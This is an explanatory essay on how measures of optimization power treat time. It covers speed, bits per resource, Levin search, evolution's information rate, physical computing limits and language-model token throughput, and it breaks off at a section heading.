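# Time in optimization: speed, planning horizon and discounting

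## What is optimization power, and what does it say about time?

In the theory of agents and artificial intelligence, optimization is any process that pushes the world toward some outcomes and away from others. A chess program optimizes when it steers a game toward checkmate, and a building crew optimizes when it turns a pile of timber into a house. Natural selection also optimizes, without a mind or intentions. All three processes produce outcomes that would almost never arise on their own.

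These systems differ enormously in how fast they work and how far ahead they look. The chess program answers in seconds, while evolution takes geological ages. The builders work from a drawing of a house that will exist next year, whereas natural selection favours whatever reproduces now. Yet the best-known measures of how strongly a system optimizes leave out both differences. Most of these measures come from LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk. They are easiest to follow with a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

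### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. An *action* is a move available to the agent in that state. After the action, the environment changes to a new state, often partly by chance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this is usually formalized, as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a *reward*, which is a single number the agent receives for each transition. The agent's *policy* sets the probability of each available action in every state.

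Time in this picture is a series of discrete steps, and the sequence of states at those steps is a *trajectory*. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole trajectory. A large reward in the distant future can therefore matter more than mediocre immediate rewards, as *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on automated theorem proving, points out.

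A *target region* is the set of states that count as success, such as every chess position in which the opponent is in checkmate. A state is either in the target region or outside it, whereas rewards can vary in size.

### Improbability in bits

The standard measure goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from a Toyota Corolla. It contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would give a vehicle at all, let alone one as good as a Corolla. Whoever designed the car hit a tiny region in a vast space, and the measure expresses how tiny. Take the optimizer's preference ordering, that is, its ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

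OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

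Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely in the absence of an optimizer, which they seldom are. MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, therefore replaces the count with a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody acts:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Now 2 bits means that the world, left alone, had a one in four chance of turning out at least this well. Reaching the second best of the eight outcomes counts as only 1 bit if the world would have ended up in one of the best two half the time anyway, but as 5 bits if it would have done so one time in 32.

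A score in bits always depends on the default, meaning what somebody assumed would have happened otherwise. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair (2023) imagines a rocket that carries rock samples from a distant planet back to Earth. An observer who knows nothing about the rocket might spread the probability evenly over all the space that contains both planets, and the safe return of the samples then scores a great many bits. An observer who knows how much energy the fuel will release can rule out most of that space, so the same landing scores fewer. One commenter on MacDermott's post wrote that finding the right default is basically the entire problem, which seems fair, at least outside toy examples.

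The measure also doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another. It uses only the ranking, so the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott tried to account for these differences by measuring what share of the expected value, above that of the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The attempt failed because anyone could make the score as low as they liked by adding a terrible outcome with no chance of occurring.

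### Systems that recover from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimizing system by how it behaves on the way to its target. It is a physical system that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations, called its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. The building crew qualifies because if someone takes down a wall at night, the crew puts it up again in the morning. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies weakly, and a growing tree rather strongly. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

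Flint names three quantities in which optimizing systems differ, and neither speed nor planning horizon is among them. *Robustness* is the number of ways one can disturb the system without diverting it from its target, and how large a disturbance it can absorb. *Duality* is the degree to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides neatly in this way, but a tree does not. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change, such as altering a few of the robot's memory cells, can give the system a new target.

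He mentions time once. Any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, so he suggests, as an optional refinement, that the system need only tend toward the target "up to time T". This limits how long the tendency must last, but it doesn't favor systems that reach the target sooner.

His first example shows how much this leaves open. A short program finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from the guess 1, computes the slope of an error function, moves a small step downhill, and repeats. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it. Flint observes that such interference may change the number of steps but not the answer. From its starting guess, the program needs roughly 1,300 steps with the step size in his code, 0.001, and roughly 13,000 to reach the same answer with a step size of 0.0001.

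The slow version is the better optimizer if we judge by robustness. If we overwrite the guess with 30, the fast version overshoots further at every step and never comes back, while the slow one still settles on the square root of two. Flint suggests that any number the computer can represent would work as a starting point, but that overstates what the code can do as he prints it. Speed and robustness can therefore conflict, and a definition based on robustness alone would favour the program that takes ten times as long.

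### Where time drops out

Improbability measures also leave out how long a system takes to reach a state. The formula uses only an ordering, a default distribution and the state reached. If two systems bring the world into the same state, one within a second and the other after a century, their scores are equal as long as the ordering and default distribution are the same for both.

Altair accepts this and calls the degree of optimization a "timeless, static feature of each state". A state does not score higher for leading to a better one. Rock samples in a rocket that is ready for launch rank no higher than samples that blew up on the way, since neither are safely on Earth. Altair measures change as the difference between the scores of two states, which also ignores how long the change took.

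Time can still affect optimization power indirectly, because the default distribution may change from one moment to the next, as Altair allows. Suppose a pond has a one in sixteen chance of being frozen on a day in late autumn and a one in two chance in January. A machine that freezes it exerts 4 bits of optimization power in autumn and 1 bit in January. But this difference comes from the weather, and two machines that freeze the pond on the same day get the same score even if one takes a minute and the other takes six hours.

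Repetition also increases the measured total. A reader of Yudkowsky's second post on the subject, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), calculated that a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits for one solution and 6 bits for two, because bits add up over independent tasks. The total grows with each puzzle solved, even though the machine gets no stronger.

Recent formal work still uses static measures of optimization power. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents an agent's optimizing power with a single number, k. At k = 0 the probabilities of the world's states are unchanged, and as k grows they concentrate on the states that the agent values most. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a parameter λ, for "optimization pressure", to set how far an agent's behaviour may depart from a uniform random choice among policies. Neither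 k nor λ distinguishes an agent that needs an afternoon from one that needs decades. This simplification is reasonable for the questions these papers address, mainly what happens when a strong agent pursues a flawed objective.

In the comments on *Optimization*, Tim Tyler objected that if one leaves out the number of trials, the time and the resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn. For example, a target with a default probability of one in 2⁶⁰ is worth 60 bits. A machine that checks a billion candidates a second needs more than 36 years to go through them all, yet it gets the same 60 bits as a method that finds the same solution in a minute.

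Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the same discussion that a target's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to reach if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically unreachable without one.

Yudkowsky replied that optimization power is the ability to shape the world, while intelligence is the efficient use of time, computing power and other resources in doing so. He proposed measuring intelligence by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources spent. His reply is consistent, but it gives Tyler most of what he asked for, because one can't tell from the bits alone whether a search was brilliant or was brainless but had enough time.

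A better defence appeared four years later in a LessWrong discussion, *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). The measure scores the outcomes a system brings about, and real systems face deadlines. An AI that spends a year on exhaustive search, finds nothing, and is then destroyed by its enemies scores zero. Tyler answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores, so the metric is not well defined. His opponent replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an abstract algorithm.

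The reply works, and it is probably the right way to apply the measure to a physical system in a dangerous world. But it adds only a cut-off, so a system that succeeds a minute before the deadline still scores the same as one that succeeded eleven months earlier.

### What a static score is good for

The measure is still useful for judging whether an optimizer was at work, a question in which time hardly matters. The score measures how surprising a result this good would be without an optimizer, and *Measuring Optimization Power* concludes that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for one. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gives the example of alien machinery adrift in space. Someone who finds in it flexible cables that superconduct at high temperature can infer that something designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for or whether the work took a week or ten thousand years.

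Measuring optimization power does not require knowing how the optimizer works. A spectator can predict that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will win a game without being able to predict any of its moves. The same scale applies in principle to a computer, a company and natural selection, whose internal workings have almost nothing in common.

A result that chance would rarely match is not always evidence of an optimizer. One commenter observed that the evidence depends on how likely the result is both with and without an optimizer. If every optimizer that might have been present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The target also has to come from somewhere other than the result. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and anyone who declares afterwards that this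 sequence was the goal can claim 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to accept a supposed goal only if it makes further observations easier to predict.

### How fast, how far ahead, and how much the future counts

A static score leaves out three aspects of time. The first is *optimization speed*, how fast a system moves the world into its target region. The second is the *planning horizon*, how far into the future lie the consequences that influence the system's choices. The third is how much a late consequence weighs against an early one. Reinforcement learning usually represents this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay.

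Knowing an optimizer's speed, planning horizon or discount rate does not tell us the other two. An airbag controller fires within milliseconds and takes no account of anything after the crash. A forester who plants oaks works slowly, for a harvest a century away. Two foresters may expect that same harvest and still plant different trees, because one values timber in a hundred years almost as much as timber today and the other values it only a tenth as much.

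## How can the speed of optimization be measured?

The most direct measure of optimization speed is the time a system takes to bring the world into its target region. When chance affects this time, the measure becomes the *expected time to arrival*, the average over many runs. Measuring it requires only a clock and a target, and it is often the only measure people need for a machine with a single job.

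The average time is useless for a system that sometimes never reaches its target, because any chance of such a run makes the expected time infinite. Flint's program for the square root of two, for example, never reaches the answer if it starts from the guess 30 with the larger step size. The probability of reaching the target by a deadline, such as 90% within an hour, is a safer measure.

Arrival times are also of little use for comparing systems with different targets. Suppose one machine freezes the pond in six hours in January, and another freezes it in eight hours in late autumn. The autumn machine is slower, but its result is worth 4 bits and the January result only 1. Dividing bits by hours seems to correct for this, giving the autumn machine 1/2 bit per hour and the January machine 1/6.

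### Why bits per second is not a constant

Bits per second is a problematic measure because the figure depends on how long the system runs. This is true even of the simplest possible searcher, which draws *n* outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best one.

If the distribution is continuous, no two outcomes tie, and a draw has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the top tenth, a one-in-a-hundred chance of landing in the top hundredth, and so on. The default probability of an outcome at least as good as the draw, *p*, is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score in natural-logarithm units, −ln *p*, then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

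The best of *n* draws has the highest score, so its average score equals the average time until the last of *n* atoms has decayed. With *n* atoms left, the next decay comes after 1/*n* units of time on average. With *n* − 1 left it takes another 1/(*n* − 1), and so on down to the last atom, which takes 1. The sum is the *n*th harmonic number, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits:

H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

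average score of the best of n draws = H(n) ÷ ln 2 bits

This comes to about 10.8 bits for 1,000 draws and 20.8 bits for a million. H(*n*) grows like the logarithm of *n*, so once *n* is large, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit. A machine that makes 1,000 draws a second gains 10.8 bits in its first second but takes more than a quarter of an hour to gain the next ten. Its average speed drops from 10.8 bits per second to 0.02, although the machine hasn't changed. Even a single draw gives 1.4 bits on average, so a system that doesn't search at all has a positive speed.

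Better feedback can let a searcher achieve the same amount of optimization much faster. Suppose the target is one particular string of 100 binary digits and the default is a string produced by 100 coin flips, so that hitting the target counts as 100 bits of optimization. A searcher who learns after changing each digit whether the change helped can go through the string once, keeping the changes that helped and undoing the others, which takes at most 100 trials. A searcher who learns only whether the whole string is correct needs about 2¹⁰⁰ trials to achieve the same 100 bits, which would take roughly 40 trillion years at a billion trials a second.

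The informed searcher's speed also changes, but it rises. If strings with more correct digits rank higher, a typical random string has 50 correct digits and scores about 1 bit. Halfway through the flips, about 75 digits are correct, which scores 22 bits. The second half of the flips adds the other 78 bits, 6.7 of them from the last correction.

Numerical analysts often use the *rate of convergence* instead, which measures how quickly the distance to the target shrinks. Near the square root of two, Flint's program with the larger step size removes about 1.6% of the remaining error at each step, so the error halves every 43 steps. Each halving adds one correct binary digit to the answer, so the speed in bits per step is constant here. Newton's method, an older procedure that also uses the slope, roughly doubles the number of correct digits with every step. From the same starting guess, it gets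 closer in four steps than Flint's program does in 1,300.

A rate of convergence requires a distance that shrinks over time. The blind searcher has no such distance to guide it, since a guess with 99 correct digits gets the same "no" as a guess with 50. The rate also usually describes behaviour near the target, but a system may spend most of its time getting near it.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's proposal to divide optimization power by the resources used is a more general version of bits per second, and it has the same defect. The random searcher averages about 0.01 bits per draw over 1,000 draws and 0.00002 over a million, so by this measure running longer makes it about 500 times less intelligent. The comparison is fair only between systems that use the same resources or reach the same result, and even then it gives only a ranking rather than a scale.

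It is also unclear what counts as a resource. In the discussion of *Optimization*, a reader said that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could probably build nothing better than a litter. The tools are resources, but so, arguably, is the century of engineering knowledge he would look up online. Yudkowsky answered that this is why he speaks of optimization *processes*, because building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which resources to include in the denominator.

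Deep Blue raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the programmers only had to write the program once, whereas the machine has to work through every game afresh. The time counted towards one victory could therefore be a few hours of computing, or it could include a share of the years that IBM's engineers spent. Yudkowsky also suggested measuring how much prior optimization a system needed in order to get the same result from equal or fewer resources. This would include the engineers' work, but somebody would then have to measure the optimization in the design, and would again have to decide what to count.

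Even a complete list of resources can't be added up into one number, because hours, joules and memory have different units. McCoy, Wu and Butzin-Dozier (2025), in *Capability-Per-Resource*, argue that AI developers should treat efficiency as a primary goal, and they list a 10–20% saving in computation separately from an eightfold reduction in memory. Market prices could put both on one scale, but then a chess program would count as more intelligent whenever memory got cheaper.

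Dividing by resources works best when one resource is scarce and everyone agrees on the task. Time is often that resource.

### Levin's exchange rate between time and bits

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a more principled way to combine time with bits in the 1970s. His *universal search* runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program that is L bits long a share of 1/2ᴸ of the computing time. If some program of that length finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, universal search finds a solution in at most about 2ᴸ × *t* steps. The logarithm of this bound is L + log₂ *t*, and Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, is the smallest value this sum can take. For a string *x*:

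Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs that output x, of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

Doubling the running time adds one bit to the sum, just as one more bit of program length does. This matches random search, where doubling the time adds about one bit to the result.

Kt removes the advantage of exhaustive search that Tyler complained about. If each check counts as one step, the earlier exhaustive search through 2⁶⁰ candidates at a billion a second needs only a short program, but its running time adds 60 bits. A method that finishes in a minute on the same machine takes about 2³⁶ steps, which adds 36 bits. The faster method has the lower total unless its program is more than 24 bits longer.

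The logarithm gives little weight to differences in running time that matter in practice. Taking a year instead of a day adds only 8.5 bits, even if the answer is needed by tomorrow. Universal search is mostly of theoretical interest, because the factor 2ᴸ is already too large for any computer when the shortest useful program is 100 bits long.

### A test against the clock

Levin's idea also found its way into the measurement of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed scoring an agent by its expected total reward in every computable environment, with more weight on simpler environments:

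intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. K depends on the choice of reference computer, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts that choice. The formula does not include computation time, and the environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century to choose each action can get the same score as one that chooses the same actions immediately.

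José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to repair this in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), which proposes an "anytime" test. They replace K with a variant of Kt, so that environments that take longer to compute their next response count as more complex. Each exercise also lasts for a set period of physical time, so an agent that acts faster gets more interactions in which to learn how the environment works and use what it has learned. In the environments they allow, random behaviour earns an average reward of zero, so an agent that acts randomly gains nothing on average by acting faster.

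The test starts with simple environments and short exercises. The environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly, and the exercises get longer as the test goes on. The examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

Speed therefore affects an agent's score, but we cannot determine speed from the score alone. An agent that learns quickly but has a low maximum score may beat a slower agent with a higher maximum in a ten-minute test, yet lose to it in a ten-hour test.

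### How many bits per generation can natural selection gain?

Researchers have argued about the speed of natural selection for longer than that of any other optimizer, and they usually measure it in bits per generation. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 post by Yudkowsky, has the simplest calculation. If two parents have 16 children on average and the population stays the same size, all but two of the 16 die or fail to reproduce. Two in 16 is one in eight, so selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation. Yudkowsky puts the figure for mammals at about 1 bit.

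The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant through a whole population does not depend on how strongly selection favours it. Motoo Kimura then equated this number with the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts. In 1961 he put the maximum rate at 1 bit per generation, assuming that a generation is the time in which the population can double.

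In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, Worden (2022) defends a similar bound, which he first published in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, a species gains less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, so the limit for 16 offspring is again about 3 bits. He counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour across the species. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and selection leaves only the blue, the species has gained one bit.

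Short bursts of evolution can exceed Worden's limit. For example, moles that had lost their eyes but kept the genes for them could regain eyes within a few generations. Worden maintains that the long-run limit holds for sexual reproduction too, though he admits that his proof is not rigorous.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation, and then the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in sexual reproduction, it can gain on the order of √G bits. In a random population, an individual's number of good positions typically differs from the average by about √G/2. Removing the less fit half raises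 the average by most of that amount, and mixing the survivors' genes restores the variation. With G at 100 million, Worden's figure for humans, this allows up to about 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so fitness behaves more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This is a fair objection to using MacKay's number for real animals, but it doesn't establish Worden's own limit for sexual species. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Kimura's relation holds very generally in asexual populations but fails with recombination.

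The two men also count different things. MacKay counts good positions in the genome, while the other measure is the improbability of the result. In the first generation the average genome gains about 4,000 good positions, but roughly one random genome in five is at least that good, so the improbability is only about 2 bits. Each good position gained later adds far more improbability, as it did for the informed searcher with the 100-digit string. Averaged over the whole climb, the improbability does increase by thousands of bits per generation.

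Counting the bits in a finished genome can also give a wrong result. A common method assigns two bits to every DNA position at which a change would reduce fitness. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, test this method on a standard model of evolution, with a genome of 5 million positions that starts out random. If each position affects fitness independently, selection must change about three quarters of the positions to reach the best genome. If every position alters the effect of every other, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would reduce fitness.

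The method gives 10 million bits in both cases, even though selection changed only one position in 300,000 in the second. Dividing those 10 million bits by the number of generations would produce an absurd speed. Peck and Waxman instead propose measuring how much the theory of natural selection reduces our uncertainty about an organism once we know how fit each possible type would be.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a general bound on the information that selection can accumulate per generation. The bound depends on population size and on how much fitness varies within the population, so this more recent theory doesn't support a single figure for all species.

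### Trials in series and in parallel

Recombination speeds up evolution in MacKay's model because it combines helpful mutations that arose in different individuals at the same time. Without it, these mutations compete, and a lineage can have two of them only if one arises after the other. The same number of trials can therefore take very different amounts of time, depending on how many of them need the results of earlier trials.

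Random draws don't depend on each other's results, so they can all run at the same time. A thousand machines making 1,000 draws each will, on average, find as good a result as one machine making a million draws, in a thousandth of the time. The informed searcher's 100 flips can also run at the same time, on 100 copies of the string.

Now suppose the feedback shows only how many digits are correct before the first mistake. A single machine has to find the digits in order, which takes up to 100 rounds. With 1,024 machines, each can try a different setting of the next ten digits, and the number of rounds falls to 10. With about a million machines, it falls only to 5.

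A useful description of speed includes both the total number of trials and the length of the longest chain in which each trial depends on the one before. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this length "serial causal depth". The human brain has a great many neurons working at once, but each fires only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does within one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence.

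Yudkowsky believes that human science depends heavily on this kind of depth, and that an extra decade helps it much more than extra scientists do. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game on the internet between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team", in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. The team chose its moves by vote and played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a later note that the example is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the team's discussion forum during the game.

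His broader claim about science rests largely on his impression that progress has not kept pace with the number of scientists. He admits that the sociology of science is not his field. He also considers other explanations, such as that the problems have become harder and that scientific institutions waste much of the added effort. If waste is the main cause, a better organized group of researchers, human or artificial, could gain much more from working in parallel.

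## How fast can an artificial optimizer compute and act?

A chain of dependent steps takes at least as long as its steps added together, however many machines share the work. Physics sets a minimum time for a single step of computation, but real chips are far slower than that limit. Steps that involve the outside world often take the longest.

### The fastest possible step

A computer performs an operation by changing from one physical state to another that can be told apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a minimum time:

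minimum time for one change of state = h ÷ 4E

Here E is the system's average energy above the lowest energy it can have, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In quantum mechanics, a changing state combines energy levels that each oscillate at a frequency proportional to their energy. The state becomes distinguishable from its starting point only when these oscillations are far enough out of step, which takes longer when the energy is lower. Earlier bounds used the spread of the energies instead of the average, and because the spread has no upper limit for a given average, they allowed unlimited speed.

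The minimum applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can change state at most half as fast, so an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. The bound still holds, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies exactly which systems can reach it.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applied the bound to a one-kilogram computer. He assumed that all of its mass was available as energy, which by E = mc² is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Such a computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd used the faster rate, for a system that alternates between two states, so the limit for a long sequence of states is half as large.

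Bremermann's limit, an older figure from the 1960s, is a quarter of Lloyd's. Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that a system of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics faulted the argument for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, a problem that Margolus and Levitin's proof avoids.

Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer, whose memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the limit a thousand times stricter for parallel computation and a billion times stricter for serial computation. Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic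 nuclei, and if each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, together they would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Current hardware is far below these figures. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* lists Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, at 7.2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second. The rack weighs more than a tonne, so it performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per kilogram. That is about 25 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter and about 36 below his ultimate limit and Bremermann's. The true gaps are a few orders of magnitude smaller, because one arithmetic operation consists of many elementary ones.

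### Energy per operation

Heat is a more pressing constraint for chip designers. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Information is never destroyed under the laws of physics, so the information in an erased bit ends up in the random motion of molecules.

Landauer's minimum limits speed only when the power supply is fixed, since one watt is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second. The minimum doesn't apply to operations that can be run backwards, such as turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, because they erase nothing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be built from such reversible operations.

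Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's H100 chip at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Each operation uses about 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, but this overstates the waste because a 16-bit operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips of the present type could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, efficiency could rise about 200-fold with present technology, and about a million-fold in total by approaching Landauer's limit. At 40% a year, the 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

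### Why a bigger computer is not simply faster

The Margolus-Levitin bound limits the total number of operations per second, however a designer arranges them. Lloyd points out that dividing the energy among N logic gates makes each gate N times slower. The designer can have many slow gates or a few fast ones, and a task that consists of one long chain of steps needs the fast ones.

Distance also adds delay. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, or 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor. A signal needs at least a microsecond, or 3,000 cycles, to cross a 300-metre data centre. A step that needs results from every part of a computer therefore takes longer in a larger one. In Lloyd's one-litre machine, a bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other, so most of the machine's work would have to be parallel. He calculates that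 the computation becomes entirely serial only if the kilogram is compressed into a black hole.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would complete a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. But a signal to the other side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, and in that time the system would do as much thinking as a human does in more than 18 hours.

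Signal speed limits how large a fast mind can be. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. For a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, the equivalent delay is 1.5 microseconds. Light travels 450 metres in that time, so the machine can be at most 450 metres wide. At a million times human speed, the limit is 45 centimetres. A larger mind could be just as fast if its parts rarely needed to exchange information, but it would then work more like an organization than a single thinker.

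### Why language models write one token at a time

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes each token from all the text before it, so it must finish the ninth token before it can start the tenth. When it reads a prompt, it can process the tokens together because they are all there from the start. As Schreiber explains in an article for the AI company Aleph Alpha, reading speed therefore depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while writing speed depends mostly on memory speed.

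Memory matters because the chip has to fetch the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers that training has set, for every new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token on a single chip as the longer of two times:

fetching = bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic = 2 × number of parameters × number of requests ÷ operations per second

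An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory and has to read all of a model's parameters to generate each token, so a 70-gigabyte model can't exceed about 48 tokens per second for one user. Serving more users at once doesn't slow the chip down at first, because it can read the parameters once for all of them. With 16-bit parameters, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 300 simultaneous requests.

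Several chips can each fetch a share of the parameters, but then they have to combine their results four times in every layer of the model. Erdil's simplified formula for this, with one microsecond for each hop between chips, is:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes of parameters ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes. With this design, its maximum speed is about 234 tokens per second, reached with 26 H100s. For each token, the chips spend 1.6 milliseconds fetching the model's weights from memory and 2.6 milliseconds exchanging results. Four times as many chips would cut fetching to 0.4 milliseconds but raise the time spent exchanging results to 5.9, slowing the model to about 160 tokens per second.

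The same calculation gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters and 56 for GPT-4, if outside reports of its architecture are right. For large models, speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger is about 10 times slower. Speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed requires eight times the bandwidth.

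The formula leaves out long prompts and some fixed delays, so real services should be slower than these maximums. Erdil cites 2024 measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis of about 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model and 150 for Llama 3 70B, both within a factor of about 2.5 of the maximums.

Newer chips have both more memory and faster memory. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes, calculates that a chip of Nvidia's Rubin generation needs about 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, compared with 24 for the older H100, and that this time has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations. A model that fills a new chip's memory therefore doesn't run much faster than a smaller model that filled an old chip's memory.

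One way to shorten the wait is *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so part of the serial work is done in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, this can double the speed at no extra cost. Specialized hardware can increase speed even more. mlechner reports in *The Economics of LLM Inference* that OpenAI offers a version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex at 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, though this is an advertised speed, not an independent measurement.

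Epoch AI equates human reading speed with about 10 tokens per second, so the fastest of these services writes about 100 times faster than a person reads. An ordinary service writes a few times faster than a person reads. The underlying hardware performs sequential steps at a far higher rate. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor runs through about 10¹⁴ events in sequence in a day. A nonstop conversation lasting 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only 10¹² remarks.

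### What fast thinking does for a slow project

Most projects include steps that don't get faster when someone thinks faster. Cells divide at their own pace, concrete needs weeks to harden, and a clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Other people also take time to answer a letter or approve a permit.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the relevant point in 1967, about programs that run only partly in parallel. If a share w of the time can't be shortened and the rest becomes s times faster, the gain is:

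overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting, then thinking 50 times faster cuts the thinking to 1.8 days and the project to 11.8, making the project about 8.5 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would make it just under 10 times faster. If half the time is spent waiting, faster thinking alone can never quite double the project's speed. With only 1% waiting, thinking 50 times faster makes the project about 34 times faster.

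The result depends heavily on w, which varies between fields. Yudkowsky puts mathematics at one extreme, since its progress depends on little except the mathematicians' thinking. High-energy physics and astronomy are at the other extreme. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by the shortage of telescope time.

### Can a fast thinker get around the delays?

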